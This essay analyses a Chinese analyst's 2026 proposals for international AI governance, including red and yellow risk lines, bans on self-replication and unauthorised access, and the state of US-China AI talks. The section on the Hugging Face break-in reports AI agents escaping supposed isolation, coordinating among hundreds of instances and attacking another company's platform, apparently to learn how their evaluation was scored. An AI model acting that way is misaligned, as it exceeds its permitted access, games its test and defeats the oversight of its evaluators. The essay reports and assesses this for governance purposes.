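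Much of the complaint is true. Washington does restrict chip exports to hold back a rival, and supporters of the policy say so openly. But China also uses trade for strategic ends. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October it announced much broader controls, then suspended them the following month.

Li could answer that China was responding to American pressure. MERICS, a German research institute specialising in China, partly supports this, finding that American policy has made self-reliance a necessity for Beijing, but it adds that the goal is not new and that the Communist Party has traditionally seen science and technology in terms of national security. Zeng's study of Beijing's AI rhetoric also dates from 2021, before the main American controls on AI chips. In her May 2025 column, Li noticed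 a similar habit in Washington, describing Americans as building their own "whole-nation system", the Chinese term for state-led mobilisation.

In the 2026 article, she concedes that every country gives national security top priority and that this has "both rationality and legitimacy". She also warns that abandoning security limits altogether could lead to mass surveillance and military misuse. So she can't fault the United States merely for putting its own security first, only for going too far. But her examples of going too far, such as interpreting security "broadly" or using it as a political instrument, are accusations that the US and Chinese governments will readily make against each other.

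A fairer test might be whether a measure addresses a specific danger, whether a narrower one would be enough, and whether the government imposing it would accept the same measure from a rival. The broadest American chip controls and China's rare earth controls would probably fail the last part.

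## Her proposals for international AI rules

In the last part of her article in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, Li largely moves from complaining about Washington to proposing remedies. She tells governments to stop hoping for a complete set of rules and to start with problems on which they already agree. Cooperation on those should build enough trust for harder rules later. The exception is strict limits on the most dangerous AI, which she thinks the world needs soon. But those limits require trust that the slower work has not yet produced.

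### Where to begin

Li chooses her starting points by consensus, urgency and technical feasibility, and arrives at six:

- standards for grading AI risks, with early warnings shared worldwide
- ways to assess the safety, transparency and explainability of large models
- data security, privacy and the responsible use of data
- technical cooperation on identifying, tracing and countering deepfakes
- preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks and responding to them together
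- human oversight of autonomous weapons, and minimum ethical limits

Deepfakes and cyberattacks are good choices, since every government is a potential victim. Autonomous weapons are an odd choice, because governments are seriously polarised over whether to sign a treaty on them, according to Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China, writing in the same issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance*. Data is also difficult, as Li's co-authors on cyber sovereignty admitted in 2021. She seems to have mixed issues governments agree on with issues she thinks they should agree on.

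### Small groups and the UN

She proposes doing easy things before hard ones, technical work before rules, and pilot projects before broader arrangements. Two or a few countries might test models together or align a standard, and others could then copy what works. She would let companies, research institutes and industry associations do some of this without waiting for governments, though she values their work mainly as groundwork for official institutions.

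Putting technology before rules assumes that technical work is less political than rule-making. Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University gives some reason to doubt this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She writes that experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are political. Chinese and American researchers also now have fewer chances to meet, and she wants them to be able to talk without fearing for their reputations or future travel. If she is right, small technical projects need political protection before they can build any trust.

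As the next step, Li proposes a "core governance circle" of countries that largely agree and have complementary interests and a good basis for cooperation. They would share information, align standards, test models jointly and handle emergencies together, and their success would attract other countries. She names no members. If members must largely agree, China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are unlikely to be in the same circle.

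Two rival groups of countries may already be forming. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization also started work there, and Xiao notes that some in Washington saw it as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Few of China's 28 partners are likely to train the most advanced models, so they would give up little by promising to suspend one, and the promise would have little effect.

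Li thinks that smaller groups and UN leadership are compatible. She wants governments to strengthen the UN's "leading role" and to support regional and smaller arrangements alongside it, with no single actor monopolising the debate. This could work if the smaller groups only test rules and the UN decides which ones to apply generally. But countries that write a technical standard first usually shape what latecomers adopt, which is how the "house rules" that Beijing rejects come about. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) records that the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include China, have also rejected fragmented and duplicated AI governance. Li does not explain how the smaller groups would avoid producing house rules of their own.

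### Governing AI with AI

She also proposes using AI for some of the governance work. AI models would monitor the world in real time for deepfakes, automated cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion, maliciously retrained models, and models that have escaped control. Other systems would simulate risks in advance and trace attacks and AI-generated content to their source.

Li also proposes what she calls agile governance, in which rules would change quickly. Regulators would let companies try new products in "sandboxes", under supervision and within limits, and would issue interim guidelines instead of waiting for a finished law. They would review the rules regularly and keep a fast channel for serious new risks. Safety requirements would apply to an AI system from research and data collection to retirement, with algorithm registration, safety testing and ethical review before launch.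 China already makes companies register many algorithms, so some of this would extend Chinese practice to other countries. Li suggests standard compliance tools to keep costs down for small firms.

Interim rules and sandboxes are a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because a government can undo a temporary rule more easily than a law. The monitoring network is much less realistic. Malicious retraining, unlike the spread of deepfakes, happens on private computers. It is hard to imagine American developers opening their systems to a network that Beijing helps to run, or Chinese developers opening theirs to one that Washington helps to run. Detecting the manipulation of public opinion would also require monitoring what people post, and Li doesn't say who would control the network.

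### Red and yellow lines

Li draws a red line at "intolerable" risks, which she defines as those with a credible path to mass casualties, societal collapse, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to humanity's existence. If a model crossed this line, its developer would have to suspend research and deployment immediately. A third party would then verify the risk, the strictest controls would apply, and those in charge would contain the danger.

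Her yellow line is lower, and a model crosses it by showing abnormal capabilities, overstepping its boundaries or tending towards risk. This triggers a full assessment, closer monitoring, stronger safeguards and restrictions on where people may use the model, but Li does not require the developer to stop work.

She then lists five groups of uses that countries should ban or restrict, as a way of putting the red line into practice:

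- Weapons: humans must keep the final decision over autonomous weapons, which may not carry out lethal attacks without human supervision.
- Cyberattacks: AI may not carry out large-scale destructive attacks autonomously.
- Weapons of mass destruction: nobody may use AI to design, make or spread dangerous biological agents or related technologies.
- Manipulation: nobody may use AI for large-scale political deception, forged identities, the manipulation of public opinion or the creation of social division.
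- Loss of control: AI may not copy itself, improve itself or gain wider access across computer systems without human approval.

Li says her thresholds build on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Li would replace the companies' own thresholds with international ones and make the pause compulsory.

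Her list also resembles one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which prominent Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Three of the five red lines in their Beijing statement of March 2024 closely match hers. The five cover self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception.

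The two lists differ most over deception. The scientists meant an AI system that misleads its designers or regulators about how dangerous it is, whereas Li means people using AI to mislead the public. Hers is a real problem too, but leaving out the scientists' version weakens her scheme. The third party who checks a model after it crosses the red line has to rely partly on tests, and a model that can fool its testers might pass them.

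The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It let governments choose the lines but gave examples, including autonomous weapons, self-replication and mass surveillance. Li's five groups do not include mass surveillance, although she warns about it elsewhere in the article. A ban on it would be awkward for an analyst at a Chinese state institute to propose. Her most distinctive proposal is the ban on dividing society and manipulating opinion.

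The newest IDAIS statement, from London in April 2026, shows how much depends on Li's phrase "credible path". In the text Tsinghua AIR published in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"), the scientists wrote that advanced models could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and mentioned attacks on hospitals, water supplies and power grids.

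That sounds like a credible path to the paralysis of critical infrastructure, so Li's rule, read literally, might require developers to stop work on the best existing models today. The scientists made a milder request, asking governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. Li needs a narrower definition of a credible path or a much stronger argument for stopping.

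### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Xiao adds that a Chinese open-source model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the incident.

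Li's article does not discuss this case, so this is an application of her scheme, not her own verdict. The agents clearly crossed the yellow line, because they overstepped their boundaries. They probably did not cross the red line under her general definition, because nobody died and the target was a platform for sharing models rather than something like a power grid. One could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack show a credible path to something much worse, but that would take more evidence about what they could do to a harder target.

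The incident is yellow under her thresholds but red under her list of prohibitions, which is meant to put those thresholds into practice. She wants to ban agents outright from gaining wider access without human approval, and agents that break out of a test and into another company's systems have almost certainly done that. Her ban on cyberattacks fits the incident less well, since the attack was autonomous and fairly large but not obviously meant to destroy anything.

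For OpenAI, a yellow line would have meant a full assessment, closer monitoring and restrictions on the agents' use. A red line would have meant an immediate halt to research and deployment. Li doesn't specify whether the halt would cover one model, every model built the same way or all of the company's work.

She also doesn't name anyone who could have made the decision. OpenAI would have had an obvious interest in choosing yellow. The American government could have decided, but no international body had the power to overrule it. The actual response was closer to yellow, and METR investigated afterwards. California later sued OpenAI over its safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

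### Binding rules without an inspector

Li argues that the voluntary texts AI summits produce are not enough for extreme risks, which require mandatory controls. She blames clashing interests for the texts being voluntary. To reach binding rules despite those interests, she proposes that governments first form a minimum consensus that extreme risks are real. She points to repeated appeals by hundreds of scientists and executives for binding agreements.

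Those appeals show that many experts are worried, but only governments can sign treaties. Her hope is still not absurd, because governments have accepted binding bans when they all feared the same weapon, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They could also begin with national laws based on thresholds agreed between countries. This would require less trust than giving an international body power over their companies.

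The same convention has no inspectors to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Verifying a halt to AI research might be even harder, because the work takes place on computers that also have many legitimate uses. Rival governments would have to let outsiders into their data centres or take each other's word that the computers were doing something else.

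In Li's general division of work, governments make rules and protect national security, companies take "primary responsibility" for safety, research institutions provide independent assessments, and international organisations handle coordination and oversight. She does not explicitly give any of them the authority to declare that a model has crossed a line or to inspect one against its owner's wishes, so what she calls "mandatory" is only what she hopes governments will do.

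The London scientists offered a more practical starting point. They wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models, and wanted public authorities to see potentially dangerous biological models early, so that developers would not make the important judgments alone. A government could be lenient when testing its own companies' models, but the two sides could at least compare methods. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that in the US-China talks, an endorsement by the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results.

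### Manipulation in Beijing and Brussels

Li's proposed ban on manipulating public opinion would be the hardest to apply consistently. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use deceptive or subliminal techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Chinese rules also protect consumers from some kinds of manipulation, but they forbid AI services from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or damages national unity, and the Communist Party considers guiding public opinion part of its job.

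If an exile group used AI to write thousands of accurate posts about corruption in a Chinese province, the Chinese government might well call that manipulation and an attempt to divide society. The EU probably would not, unless the group deceived its readers, for example by using fake identities. Their judgments might be reversed for a state media campaign that used AI to promote the Party's view. If both signed Li's text, each could accuse the other of breaking it and be right under its own definition.

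Li partly recognises the difficulty. Her paradox about ethics is about shared principles being interpreted differently, and deepfakes are among her examples, but she doesn't apply this to her own ban. Her general advice to begin where agreement is greatest would suggest a ban that covers forged identities but not "social division", which ordinary election campaigns also cause. Chinese and European laws already require labels on some AI-generated content, so a narrower rule about impersonation might mean the same thing in both places.

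### The UN and the US-China talks in late 2026

Li's preferred route, through the UN, has produced institutions but no rules. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, as Yao reports. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. At the Dialogue's first full meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, participants considered the panel's preliminary findings, with more detailed assessments to follow. The panel provides independent scientific assessments, so it could help define Li's thresholds, but it can't order a developer to stop.

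The talks between Washington and Beijing have moved faster. Trump and Xi agreed to them at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Zhu (2026) in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. The previous official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because of what Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

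This time the two governments made AI part of their trade talks, holding the first dialogue in September during the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gave AI a regular place on the agenda, but the officials involved also negotiate tariffs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that within days the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due in November.

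The planned subjects match Li's early priorities well. She had put shared warnings and safety assessments first, and neither requires much trust between the two countries. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let each side warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency. He also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at Shenzhen APEC meeting").

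The Shenzhen summit on 19 November was less encouraging for her red lines. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's official account described no specific safety mechanism. Given Trump's position, the end-of-year deadline in the Global Call looks out of reach.

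Bessent did report one agreement that bears directly on Li's list. He said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same remarks he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second is a much narrower commitment. Under it, a commander could let a drone choose its own targets in a small skirmish, which Li's rule on lethal attacks would forbid.

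Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In August, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The leaders met anyway, which suggests the talks can continue despite some hostility. The Shenzhen meeting may also have served as the November exchange, since neither government seems to have publicised a separate one.

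Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) thinks the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would fall well short of the power to halt research that Li proposes, but they would give the two governments a reason to define her yellow line.
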